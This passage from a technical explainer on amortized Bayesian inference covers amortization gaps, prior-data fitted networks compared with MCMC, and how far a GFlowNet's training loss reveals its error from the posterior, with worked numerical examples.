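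The small approximation gaps are partly due to joint training, in which the decoder can lower the loss by making its posteriors easier to match. The best factorized Gaussian was 1.43 nats from the posterior in the MNIST model trained with a factorized Gaussian, but 24.6 nats away in the model trained with the flexible family. When an inference network is trained for a fixed model, such as a scientific simulator, the posteriors cannot adapt in this way.

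### Richer families and larger encoders

When Cremer and colleagues widened the Gaussian encoder's layers from 200 units to 500, the amortization gap fell from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. They also retrained the decoder in these runs, so the posterior changed along with the encoder.

Another experiment avoided this problem by keeping one MNIST decoder fixed and training new encoders with no hidden layers. With a factorized Gaussian output, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. With a flexible output, they were 0.43 and 12.86 nats. The total error fell by almost 32 nats, but only about 1.5 nats of that came from the flexible family fitting the posterior better. The rest came from a smaller amortization gap, because the parameters of the learned transformations also gave the encoder extra capacity.

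Those figures describe training images. On other images the encoder did worse, and a model with a larger encoder had a lower ELBO than one with a flexible variational family, although the two models assigned the images similar likelihoods. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu and colleagues measured a total gap on MNIST test images of 8.54 nats with an ordinary encoder and 11.32 with a larger one. The larger encoder also made the decoder worse, lowering the test images' estimated log-likelihood by 0.5 nats.

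One remedy Shu and colleagues tested was to add random noise to each image before it reaches the encoder, while keeping the clean image's posterior as the training target. Noisy copies of similar images overlap, so the encoder has to give them similar outputs. With unlimited capacity, its best output for an image is a compromise between the posteriors of nearby training images, and the amount of noise determines how near they must be. Training half on noisy and half on clean images reduced the test gap from 8.54 to 6.34 nats on MNIST and from 28.90 to 23.40 on Caltech 101 Silhouettes, a set of object outlines. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the gap rose slightly from 12.03 to 12.56, although the decoder improved there too. Capping the size of the encoder's weights had broadly similar effects.

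Too much noise makes the encoder underfit, so the noise level has to be tuned. The method is much less necessary when the network trains on a fresh simulation at every step.

### Refining the answer for each input

Refining the network's output separately for each input also reduces the amortization gap. In the earlier Gaussian model, an encoder with slope 0.4 outputs a mean of 4 at x = 10, where the posterior mean is 5. The gradient of the ELBO with respect to the mean m is x − 2m, which can be computed without knowing the posterior mean. At m = 4 the gradient is 2, so a step of size 0.25 moves the mean to 4.5, and two more steps move it to 4.75 and 4.875. The error falls from 1 nat to 0.016 nats. Three steps from the prior mean of 0 would leave an error of 0.39 nats, so starting from the encoder's output still saves steps.

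Several methods build on this idea. As Cremer and colleagues recount, Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman refined the encoder's output in this way during training, which helped on high-dimensional, sparse data. Hoffman instead ran MCMC from the encoder's output, which can also reduce the approximation gap because MCMC is not confined to the encoder's family. In 2018, Kim, Wiseman and three co-authors proposed semi-amortized inference, in which training accounts for the later refinement, so the encoder learns to provide good starting points. The same year, Marino, Yue and Mandt proposed iterative amortized inference, which replaces the gradient rule with a network that takes the current estimate and its gradient and outputs a better estimate, repeating this several times.

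Refinement gives up some of the speed that motivated amortization. It also requires a formula for the prior times the likelihood, which many simulators lack. And because each step is local, refinement is poor at restoring a hypothesis to which the network gives almost no weight. In the three-theory example, suppose the network gives theory 3 a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.2, and computes the weights with a softmax, the usual function for turning raw outputs into probabilities. The gradient for theory 3's raw output is proportional to its current weight, so one step of size 1 raises that weight only to about 0.00101. Reaching even half the correct value takes well over a hundred steps, and a weight of exactly zero never recovers.

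This limits a simple test that Margossian and Blei suggest, running a few steps of separate optimization after training to see whether the ELBO improves. In the example, the first step raises the ELBO by about 0.00005 nats, although the network is 0.22 nats from the posterior. They warn of a similar problem in high-dimensional models, where the ELBO may improve only after many steps.

### When a shared network can match separate fits

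Amortization need not cost any accuracy when the unknowns are linked only through parameters common to the whole data set. With xₙ for an observation, zₙ for its unknown and θ for the common parameters, Margossian and Blei write this structure as

p(θ, z, x) = p(θ) ∏ p(zₙ | θ) p(xₙ | zₙ, θ)

They call this a simple hierarchical model. They also prove that, among the model structures they consider, it is the only one that guarantees a suitable encoder regardless of the distributions. A model with another structure may still happen to have one for particular distributions.

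A function of xₙ alone can be enough to give the best factorized fit, even though the posterior for zₙ can depend on every observation. Suppose θ has a flat prior, zₙ has prior N(0, 1), and xₙ has distribution N(θ + zₙ, 1). The best factorized fit gives zₙ a mean of (xₙ − x̄)/2, where x̄ is the average of all observations. Because x̄ is the same for every n, this mean is a linear function of xₙ with slope 1/2 and intercept −x̄/2, and training on the whole data set can find that intercept. In a hidden Markov model, by contrast, a distant observation affects each unknown differently, so no single set of constants can summarize its effect.

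Even when a suitable function exists, a particular encoder may be unable to represent it, or training may not find it. In an experiment with 10,000 observations from a nonlinear model, encoders with two hidden layers of just four units could match the separate fits, but some runs had not converged after 20,000 steps, depending on their random starting weights. With 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, encoders at least 64 units wide matched the separate fits in about 25% less time. In a time series where each unknown depends on the previous observation, a 20-unit encoder that received only the current observation never closed the gap, but a four-unit encoder that also received the previous observation did.

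The encoder in these experiments matches the best factorized distribution, so any approximation gap remains. The theorem also applies to the observations used in training, and Margossian and Blei leave accuracy on new observations as an open question.

### Networks that output predictions directly

Prior-data fitted networks output the posterior predictive without first producing a distribution over hypotheses. Of existing systems, they are therefore the closest to the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates the probability of a statement in a given context.

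In each training cycle, a program draws a random rule connecting features to labels, generates a table that follows the rule, and hides one row's label. The network takes the other rows and the incomplete row's features as input, and outputs a probability for each possible label. The program then computes a penalty, the negative log of the probability given to the hidden label, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. After many cycles, the weights stay fixed, and a user supplies a real table in place of a simulated one.

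Müller and colleagues introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) and tested it on Gaussian processes (distributions over functions), for which a formula gives the exact posterior predictive. The networks approximated the exact answer very closely, and training on more simulated data sets brought them closer. Reuter and colleagues compared transformers with careful MCMC on models such as Gaussian mixtures, in work summarized by *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). The transformers often matched or came close to the MCMC results, and often stayed close when the test data came from a different distribution.

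Good results on Gaussian processes depend on the architecture. The exact predictive variance of a Gaussian process depends on the measurement locations but not on the measured values. Some neural processes combine locations and values in one summary, so the values affect their predicted variance. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* gives a bound on this error that includes a term more observations do not reduce. The paper recommends computing the variance from the locations alone.

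Hülskamp and colleagues considered the earlier evidence on prior-data fitted networks weak, because it came from small problems and, in one comparison, the network predicted better than the MCMC reference used to evaluate it. MCMC cannot be used with the priors behind current systems, because they generate tables from random causal diagrams with hidden variables, and the resulting likelihood has no usable formula. They therefore generated realistic features but took the labels from a small neural network with random weights, for which MCMC works. They trained prior-data fitted networks on such tables and tested them on 512 new tasks for each size of the labelling network, with between 4 and 4,096 known rows.

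For each task, the reference combined 24 MCMC chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Using more than about 12 chains did not noticeably improve its predictions. The prior-data fitted networks' average log loss was very close to the reference's, but slightly worse.

The network does less well when its error is compared with that of a single MCMC chain. With 64 known rows, the trained network's KL divergence from the combined reference was 1.7 times that of a single chain. With 4,096 rows it was 5.5 times as large, and for more than a third of inputs the network's prediction lay outside the range of all 24 chains. For a network trained on fewer large tables, the divergence was 11 times as large, and predictions fell outside the range for two thirds of inputs. Errors in the reference are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between the networks and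 the reference.

The largest errors occurred near the decision boundary, where the two labels are about equally probable. The 24 chains also disagreed most there, so the network's error on any one of these inputs is hard to separate from error in the reference. With large tables, the network also moved confident predictions toward one half. Its probabilities were still well calibrated when averaged over inputs, so good calibration does not require a close match to the exact posterior predictive.

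In a similar test with numerical labels, the error came almost entirely from tasks with little noise. In those tasks, the exact posterior narrows quickly as rows are added, but the network's predictions stayed too wide. On the largest of these tables, the network outperformed the MCMC reference because the combined chains had become too spread out, which shows that even this much MCMC is an imperfect substitute for the exact answer.

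### Inputs outside the training range

To test unusual inputs, Hülskamp and colleagues multiplied every feature by 1.5, 2 or 3. The posterior predictive under the training prior was still the correct target, because the features and the labelling rule were independent. With 64 or more known rows, the network fell further behind the reference as the scale grew. At 4,096 rows, it trailed the reference by more than the reference trailed a predictor that knew the true rule. The mix of table sizes used in training also mattered more than it had on ordinary inputs, where it made little difference. Reuter and colleagues' result was more favourable, which suggests that the effect of unfamiliar data depends heavily on how the data differ from the training distribution.

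A network can also be given tables longer than any it was trained on. TabPFN, an early system of this kind, was trained on tables of up to about 1,000 rows, but its predictions kept improving on larger ones. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, explained why, measuring error against the true label probabilities instead of the exact posterior predictive. Part of this error, the variance, depends on which rows are in the table, and the rest, the bias, remains after averaging over many tables from the same source.

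Nagler proved that the variance of a one-layer transformer vanishes as the table grows, whatever its trained parameters. This happens because attention, the mechanism that combines the rows, gives each row a shrinking share of the weight. On a rich enough set of problems, the bias can vanish only if the prediction eventually depends on just the rows most similar to the one being predicted. Attention can give dissimilar rows less weight but never zero weight, so some bias should remain.

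In simulations with five features, TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rows, but its bias levelled off at about 1,000 rows. To correct this, Nagler gave the network only the rows nearest to the one being predicted, which would be 60 out of 10,000 in this setting. The bias then continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher. A network's predictions can therefore improve with more data while becoming less accurate relative to the exact posterior predictive, which would keep converging to the truth under a suitable prior.

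*Universal priors* (2026) studies a transformer that has to infer a prior from the same data it is interpreting. On the training distribution, the transformer's estimates were very close to the exact Bayesian ones. At lengths other than the training length, it behaved much like exact inference with the likelihood raised to a power. The data have too little influence if that power is below one and too much if it is above one.

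### More training, larger networks and ensembles

Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of the same network on separate simulated data to test the effect of additional training. Their estimate of the estimation error fell 30- to 50-fold as the number of data sets grew, roughly in inverse proportion to that number, as theory predicts. But beyond about 10,000 data sets, the share of real-world predictions on which two copies chose different labels fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing the network from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%.

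The remaining disagreements may persist because they involve inputs that are rare under the prior and so barely affect the training loss. Simulation-trained networks that first compress their data can also get stuck in a local optimum. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* traces some of their errors to one where the part that summarizes the data meets the part that outputs the posterior, and offers a diagnostic for telling which part has failed.

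Averaging the copies' predictions removes some of the remaining error. For any true distribution p and copies q₁, …, q_K with average q̄,

average of KL(p ‖ q_k) = KL(p ‖ q̄) + averaging gain

The gain from averaging is zero only when the copies agree wherever p gives positive probability. Suppose the exact probability of an event is 5%. If two copies estimate it as 2% and 8%, their average is exactly right. If they estimate it as 2% and 3%, the average is only half the correct value, and the shared error can't be detected from how closely they agree.

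Hülskamp and colleagues also trained eight copies of a full-size network with 27.5 million parameters. On 170 real classification data sets, averaging the copies' predictions improved the log score by about 0.8% after each of three training stages, even though every stage also improved the individual copies. Averaging four copies gave about 85% of that improvement. Training all eight took about three times the computing time of the standard training recipe, and each prediction took eight times the computation.

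The copies also differed more from each other on data sets unlike those the prior generates. The median divergence between them was 0.0011 nats on data sets within the prior's range, and 0.0043 nats on a group of data sets that either fell outside this range, for example by having too many features, or had test rows that differed systematically from the known rows.

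## What a GFlowNet's training loss says about its error

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, have training losses with a known minimum of zero, and a network with zero loss everywhere samples from exactly the right distribution. An ELBO can't be used in the same way to judge how far a network is from the exact posterior, because its highest possible value is unknown. Scientist AI's designers propose GFlowNet-style objectives for its Predictor. In practice, though, training ends with a small average loss rather than zero, and that average covers only the outputs sampled during training. A network can therefore have the same small average loss whether its posterior is nearly exact or leaves out an important theory.

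### Building a theory step by step

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, for example a graph edge by edge or a text word by word. Each partial object is a state, and the steps never lead back to an earlier state. A trajectory is a path from the empty starting state to a finished object. The forward policy, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each next step.

The designer supplies a reward R(θ), a positive number for each finished object θ. The GFlowNet is trained to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would concentrate on the objects with the highest reward. If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, the target is the posterior, and the designer doesn't have to compute the normalizing constant. In the three-theory example, the rewards are 0.010, 0.030 and 0.010.

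Suppose theory 1 consists of assumption A, theory 2 of assumption B, and theory 3 of both. The sampler starts with no assumptions, adds one, and then either stops or adds the other. It can reach theory 3 by adding A first or B first, so the probability of theory 3 is the sum of the probabilities of those two trajectories.

Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in *GFlowNet Foundations*, develop the theory in terms of flow, which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare to water moving through pipes. A flow equal to the sum of all rewards, here 0.050, leaves the starting state. At every intermediate state the outflow equals the inflow, and the flow that reaches each finished object must equal its reward. The backward policy gives the probability of each possible previous state, and so determines how an object's flow divides among the routes to it. If theory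 3's flow of 0.010 divides equally between its two routes, the correct flows and forward probabilities are:

| State | Flow through it | Forward probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.050 | Add A: 0.3; add B: 0.7 |
| A | 0.015 | Stop: 2/3; add B: 1/3 |
| B | 0.035 | Stop: 6/7; add A: 1/7 |

Theory 1 then has probability 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2, theory 2 has 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6, and theory 3 has 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.2. These are the posterior probabilities. A different backward policy would require a different forward policy but give the same posterior.

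### Why zero loss on every trajectory gives the posterior

Large problems have far too many routes to each object for anyone to add up their probabilities. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues avoid the sum by imposing a condition on each trajectory τ separately:

Z P_F(τ) = R(θ) P_B(τ | θ)

Here P_F(τ) is the product of the forward probabilities along the trajectory, P_B(τ | θ) is the product of the backward probabilities from θ to the start, and Z is a learned number that estimates the total flow. The trajectory balance loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

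L(τ) = [ ln( Z P_F(τ) / (R(θ) P_B(τ | θ)) ) ]²

Suppose the loss is zero on every trajectory, so the condition holds for all of them. Add up both sides over the trajectories that end in θ. The left side becomes Z q(θ), where q(θ) is the sampler's total probability of producing θ. The right side becomes R(θ), because a backward walk from θ always reaches the start by some route, so the backward probabilities of those routes sum to one. Hence Z q(θ) = R(θ). Now add up over all objects. Since q sums to one, Z equals the sum of all rewards, and therefore

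q(θ) = R(θ) / Σ R(θ)

With the prior times the likelihood as the reward, q is the exact posterior and Z is the evidence, 0.050 in the example.

Other GFlowNet losses impose balance on units smaller than a full trajectory. Flow matching compares the inflow and outflow at each state, and detailed balance compares the forward and backward flow along each step. Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, impose balance on sections of a trajectory. For each of these losses, zero loss everywhere again guarantees correct sampling.

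The network described so far works for only one data set, because its reward contains the likelihood of that data. To amortize inference across data sets, the network must also take the data as input and output a separate Z for each data set. The guarantee then requires zero loss on every trajectory for every data set.

### The link to variational inference

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, show that a common form of GFlowNet training is closely related to minimizing KL(q ‖ p). Let P*(τ) = R(θ) P_B(τ | θ) / p(x) be the target probability of a trajectory, where p(x) is the evidence. The loss is then

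L(τ) = [ ln( P_F(τ) / P*(τ) ) + ln( Z / p(x) ) ]²

In on-policy training, the sampler draws the trajectories it trains on. The gradient of L(τ) with respect to the forward policy's weights is twice the expression in brackets times the gradient of ln P_F(τ). Because probabilities sum to one, the gradient of ln P_F(τ) averages to zero over the sampler's draws, so the constant ln(Z / p(x)) drops out. The average gradient of L(τ) is therefore exactly twice the gradient of KL(P_F ‖ P*).

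On average, on-policy training changes the forward policy in the same direction as variational inference does, and it also penalizes omitted hypotheses only weakly. The divergence between distributions over trajectories is never smaller than the divergence between distributions over finished objects, so reducing the trajectory divergence to zero would still give the exact posterior.

The two objectives have the same average gradient, but their values can differ greatly. If the loss is nearly zero on the sampler's own draws, the two logarithms in the formula nearly cancel, and KL(P_F ‖ P*) is close to ln p(x) − ln Z. A learned Z that is too small can therefore offset the whole divergence and leave the loss near zero.

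### A small average loss with a theory missing

Suppose a GFlowNet has learned Z = 0.04 and gives theories 1 and 2 weights of 0.25 and 0.75, nearly the same as the network that dropped theory 3. Multiplying Z by the weight gives 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.010 for theory 1 and 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.030 for theory 2. Each product equals that theory's reward, so the loss on both is zero.

Now suppose the sampler draws theory 3 with probability one in a million, divided equally between its two routes. The loss on either route is

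[ ln( 0.04 × 0.000001 / 0.010 ) ]² ≈ 154

Theory 3 has a loss of 154, but the sampler draws it with probability 0.000001, so it adds only about 0.00015 to the average loss over the sampler's own draws. There is a 90% chance that 100,000 draws never include theory 3, in which case the measured loss is practically zero. With a million draws, the chance of missing it is still 37%.

The total variation distance and KL(q ‖ p) are still 0.2 and 0.223 nats, or ln(0.05/0.04), respectively, as the previous argument predicts. Someone could detect the error from the low value of Z only if they already knew the evidence.

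### Training on other trajectories

The balance condition applies to each trajectory separately, so training can be off-policy, using trajectories from any source. If the source gives every trajectory a positive probability and the network can represent the solution, the loss still reaches its minimum only at the correct distribution.

If one training trajectory in ten comes from choosing among the three theories at random, theory 3 appears about once in thirty trajectories instead of once in a million. The average loss rises from 0.00015 to 5.1, although the sampler is no worse. The average gradient that raises theory 3's probability becomes about 33,000 times as strong.

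Variational objectives can also use trajectories from a source other than the sampler, but they must then weight each one by the ratio of its probability under the sampler to its probability under that source. Trajectory balance does not need these weights, which can vary so much that the gradient becomes very noisy.

Random choice finds the missing theory easily because there are only three. Causal graphs show which variables influence which others, and there are 29,281 possible graphs with five variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ with ten. A sampler that added edges at random would almost never build a particular ten-variable graph. Running the backward policy from a finished graph produces trajectories that lead to it, but this requires already having found the graph.

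Other methods flatten the forward policy's probabilities or reduce its chance of stopping early. A neural network can also generalize, giving suitable probabilities to objects it has never built. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues tested samplers on grids whose high-reward regions lie near the corners, with wide low-reward areas between them. A network can learn this regular layout from the regions it has visited, but there may be no such pattern to learn for a missing theory unlike any visited in training.

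Exploration can also concentrate on the wrong objects. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives the example of a sampler that usually follows its own policy but occasionally takes a random step. It can keep drawing from a region it already fits well while fitting other probable regions poorly. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, found GFlowNets sensitive to off-policy training and to training on a fixed collection of trajectories, although the reward they implicitly learned was robust to changes in the training distribution.

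### Accuracy on small causal graphs

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues compared samplers with exact posteriors over causal graphs of three, four and five variables. For each experiment they generated 100 observations from a random graph. The sampler started with no edges and added them one at a time, and its reward was the joint probability of the graph and the data. With at most five variables, they could list every graph and compute the posterior exactly.

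Error was measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 |
| Modified detailed balance, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |
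| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| KL(q ‖ p), on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| KL(q ‖ p), off-policy with weights | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods had similar errors, as expected, because their gradients are the same on average. With five variables, off-policy trajectory balance reduced the error about 500-fold compared with on-policy training. The variational method did much worse with off-policy trajectories on the larger graphs. After similar results on a molecule-building task, the researchers suspected that the variational method's importance weights made its gradients too noisy.

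These results are strong evidence that exploration can make a GFlowNet very accurate when there are few possible objects. However, the error of off-policy trajectory balance grew more than a thousandfold as the number of possible graphs rose from 25 to 29,281. A sampler could also omit graphs with a combined posterior probability of about 0.15% and still have a divergence of only 0.0005 nats.

### When the loss is small on every trajectory

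If the loss has a known upper limit on every trajectory, the zero-loss proof extends to a bound on the sampler's error. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove that if L(τ) ≤ c² for every trajectory, then

total variation distance ≤ 1 − exp(−2c)

Under this assumption, the two sides of every balance condition differ by at most a factor of exp(c). Summing over the trajectories that lead to θ shows that Z q(θ) is within the same factor of R(θ), and summing over all objects shows that Z is within that factor of the total reward. Every object therefore has at least exp(−2c) times its correct probability, which gives the bound.

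The bound guarantees a total variation distance below 0.05 only if every trajectory's loss is below about 0.00066. The average loss in the example is 0.00015, but the loss of 154 on theory 3 makes the bound almost 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. For detailed balance and flow matching, the bound's exponent also contains the maximum trajectory length, so longer trajectories need smaller losses for the same guarantee.

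Checking every trajectory is impossible in large problems. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a doctoral thesis by Deleu, derives KL bounds that also depend on the worst error over all complete trajectories, and describes them as often impractical for measuring closeness to the target. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the quantity training minimizes is an upper bound on the KL divergence. The average over the sampler's own draws is not such a bound when Z is learned, since in the example it is 0.00015 while the divergence is 0.223 nats.

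Lei and colleagues also replace the check of every trajectory with random samples. One draws m trajectories from the target by sampling θ from the exact posterior and walking backward, and n trajectories from the sampler. If all of them have loss at most c², then with confidence 1 − 2α,

total variation distance ≤ exp(2c) − 1 + ln(1/α)/m + ln(1/α)/n

With a thousand trajectories from each source, c = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.028 for any number of objects. But it requires samples from the exact posterior, which the GFlowNet was meant to provide. Ten samples from the posterior would have an 89% chance of including theory 3, while ten thousand from the faulty sampler would have only a 1% chance.

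When posterior samples are unavailable, Lei and colleagues test only a subset of objects, such as the highest-reward ones found so far. The result extends to the whole posterior only if the omitted objects have negligible total reward and Z is close to the total reward of the subset. In the example, a test of theories 1 and 2 would find perfect agreement, and Z exactly matches their total reward, but the result does not extend to the whole posterior because theory 3 holds a fifth of the total reward.

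A large loss can also occur when the total error is tiny. Lei and colleagues consider a tree with one object at the end of each branch and equal rewards, where a trained sampler gives one object far too little probability. If there are about a million objects and this one has a millionth of its correct relative weight, the loss for that object is about 191, but the total variation distance is only about one in a million. By comparison, the three-theory example had a loss of 154 and a distance of 0.2.

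To keep such spikes from destabilizing training, they add the same positive amount, called a reference flow, to the numerator and denominator of the ratio. Adding a total of 0.010 to each for theory 3 lowers the loss from 154 to 0.48, but the sampler's error does not change. Their bound corrects for the added flow, and here it is 0.9, while the actual distance is 0.2.

### How errors spread through the construction

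da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, study how the location of an imbalance affects the result. They start with a perfectly balanced network, add extra flow δ through one state, and carry it forward to the objects that can follow from that state. If F is the original total flow, then

δ/(F + δ) × (1 − S) ≤ total variation distance ≤ δ/(F + δ) × (1 − m)

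Here S is the total posterior probability of the objects that the extra flow can reach, and m is the smallest posterior probability among them. For example, an extra flow of 0.010 through state A can reach theories 1 and 3, so S = 0.4 and m = 0.2. The distance is then between 0.10 and 0.13, depending on how the extra flow divides between the two theories.

In a tree with equal rewards, the same extra flow can cause more error near the start than near the end, because more objects can be reached from there. But the theorem covers only flow added to an otherwise exact network, not arbitrary errors that remain after training. Computing S and m also requires posterior probabilities, and da Silva and colleagues say the exact calculation is infeasible for most benchmark and realistic problems.

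Further training cannot remove some of a GFlowNet's errors. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which cannot distinguish certain positions in a graph. If adding an edge at either of two such positions produces graphs with different rewards, the network must still give both additions the same probability. In an experiment with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, a standard network gave each graph a probability of one half throughout training, a total variation distance of 0.4 from the correct distribution. Giving the network the graph that each edge would produce as an additional input solved the problem. The original error therefore belonged to the part of the amortization gap caused by limited network capacity.

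### When only the average loss is known

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the sampler's error using the average loss instead of the worst one. For trajectory balance, their result is

KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q) ≤ D √(K × average loss)

D is the sum of the absolute differences between the sampler's and the target's trajectory probabilities, and is at most 2. The coverage ratio K is the largest value, across all trajectories, of a trajectory's share of D divided by its probability of appearing in training.

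In the example, D is 0.4 and theory 3 accounts for half of it. With on-policy training, theory 3 appears once in a million draws, so K is 500,000 and the bound is 3.5 nats. The actual sum of the two divergences is 2.5 nats, so the bound is reasonably close. With the one-in-ten exploration, K falls to 15 and the average loss rises to 5.1, which gives the same bound of 3.5 nats. Wrongly assuming that K is 1 during on-policy training would give a bound of only 0.005 nats.

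The theorem therefore supports the intuition that a small loss means a small error, provided training covers the places where the sampler is wrong. But K and D depend on the exact posterior, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that computing the distribution needed for the ratio is infeasible in practice. They note that *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) had also bounded total variation distance by an average squared error multiplied by a factor for mismatched distributions.

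Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, examines how many trajectories training needs. For trajectory balance, the number required for accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ is at most of order

M ln(1/δ) / ε²

where M is the largest ratio of a trajectory's target probability to its probability of being sampled. In the three-theory example, M is 200,000 on-policy and 6 with exploration. As with K, calculating M requires the target distribution.

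Another of Yu's theorems avoids M by assuming that at every training iteration each state appears with probability at least c/N, where N is the number of states and c is a fixed positive constant. The number of trajectories needed is then proportional to N times the maximum trajectory length, up to a logarithmic factor. The visitation assumption rules out the case in which training almost never reaches an important theory. Even when the assumption holds, the bound can't justify confidence in a real training run on ten-variable causal graphs, which have at least 4 × 10¹⁸ states.

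Yu's losses also differ from those in common use, which square the logarithm of a ratio. Yu instead squares the ratio minus one or, for flow matching, the difference between inflow and outflow. With Yu's version of trajectory balance, the nearly missing theory would have a loss of about 1 instead of 154. Hu and colleagues therefore caution that convergence results for one set of losses do not carry over to the other.

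### When training stops improving

Training usually stops when the loss no longer falls noticeably, which suggests that the loss gradient is small. Yu proves that, for flow matching with smooth outputs and bounded gradients, the smallest expected squared gradient over T steps is at most a constant divided by √T. For detailed balance with a fixed backward policy, the bound shrinks as T^(−1/3). The flow-matching constant depends on the starting loss, the learning rate and a bound on all gradients. A trainer could estimate these during a run, but proving the gradient bound for a large network is much harder. Neither result bounds the distance between the learned distribution and the posterior.

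Hu and colleagues connect the two with another bound:

KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q) ≤ D ( √K × ε + (M/λ) × gradient size )

Here ε measures the imbalance that no small change in the weights can reduce, and it is zero if every flow or probability has its own adjustable parameter. M is now an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the balance conditions where the sampler is wrong. λ measures how clearly changes in the weights show up on the training trajectories, and the theorem assumes it stays above zero.

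In the three-theory example, suppose each theory's raw output is a separate parameter, so ε is zero. During on-policy training, the gradient's size is only about 0.00002 because the sampler rarely draws theory 3. But λ is also small, about 0.0000015, so the bound still allows a large error. The training curve would look flat long before the sampler recovered theory 3.

With further assumptions, Hu and colleagues prove how fast training converges. If the source of trajectories is fixed, the gradient estimates have limited noise, and the learning rate falls in proportion to one over the number of steps, then after T steps

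average loss = O(ε² + 1/T)

sum of the two KL divergences = O(ε + 1/√T)

Here ε must be an upper limit that holds throughout training, and λ must stay above a fixed positive value. The second result also requires K to stay below a fixed limit. Training for a hundred times as many steps would reduce the shrinking part of the divergence bound by a factor of ten, but would not reduce ε.

The same rates hold when the source of trajectories changes during training, as in on-policy training, if those changes are small enough compared with the progress from each update. If a separate rule trains the backward policy, its updates must also shrink fast enough. Experience replay, which reuses stored trajectories, and a fixed amount of random exploration can help meet these conditions.

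This result is the most direct theoretical link between longer GFlowNet training and a more accurate posterior, but nobody can calculate its constants for a typical large network. Hu and colleagues say the assumptions about coverage, λ and changes during training still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

### Measuring progress during training

Researchers often use simpler measures, such as how many high-reward objects a sampler finds. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues tested these measures on two GFlowNet variants whose final flows did not have to equal the rewards. The variants found more high-reward objects than a standard GFlowNet but sampled from the wrong distribution. One common accuracy score divides the sampler's average reward by the target's average reward and caps the result at 100%. Both variants scored 100% on tasks of building sets and multisets, while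 the standard GFlowNet, which learned the correct distribution, scored 94% and 81%.

Their alternative, flow consistency in subgraphs, compares the relative probabilities of a small group of objects with their relative rewards and averages the mismatch over many groups. Its rank correlation with total variation distance was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and it took up to a thousand times less computation. In practice, the groups come from trajectories sampled by a policy. In the running example, a group containing only theories 1 and 2 would show no mismatch, so this measure also needs a policy that reaches theory 3 to detect the error.

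### Fine-tuning language models

A language model can serve as a forward policy because it builds text one token at a time. Each partial text has only one predecessor, so every backward probability is 1 and the loss becomes [ln(Z P_F(τ) / R(θ))]². Edward Hu and co-authors applied this method in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023). The reward can be, for example, the joint probability that a fixed language model assigns to a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Fine-tuning then trains the model to sample from the posterior over chains of reasoning given the question and answer.

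*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that such models remain prone to mode collapse, in which a sampler covers only part of its target. Their texts tend to share the same openings and have biased lengths. The paper attributes this to a weak training signal for early tokens and to replay that favours an unrepresentative set of stored texts. It proposes a loss that applies balance to opening sections of the text and uses the final reward to train the early tokens more directly.

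Losing an opening is serious because it removes every text that begins that way. If the posterior gives an opening a probability of 0.2 and the sampler gives it one in a million, all its continuations become extremely rare, even if the sampler would choose among them correctly. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues computed the exact posterior for small causal graphs by listing every graph, but nobody can do this for ten-token texts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ of them.

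## Calibration tests and importance weights

Scientists who fit simulators rarely know the exact posterior, but every simulation gives them a parameter together with the data it produced. They can use these pairs to test calibration, for example by checking whether the network's 80% intervals contain the true parameter 80% of the time. Calibration is an average over many simulated data sets, so a calibrated network can still be badly wrong on one of them. Importance weights can test the network on a single data set, but they are computed from the network's own draws, which may never include parameter values to which the network wrongly assigns almost no probability.

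### Ranking the true parameter among the network's draws

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced a test that repeats four steps many times:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that parameter.
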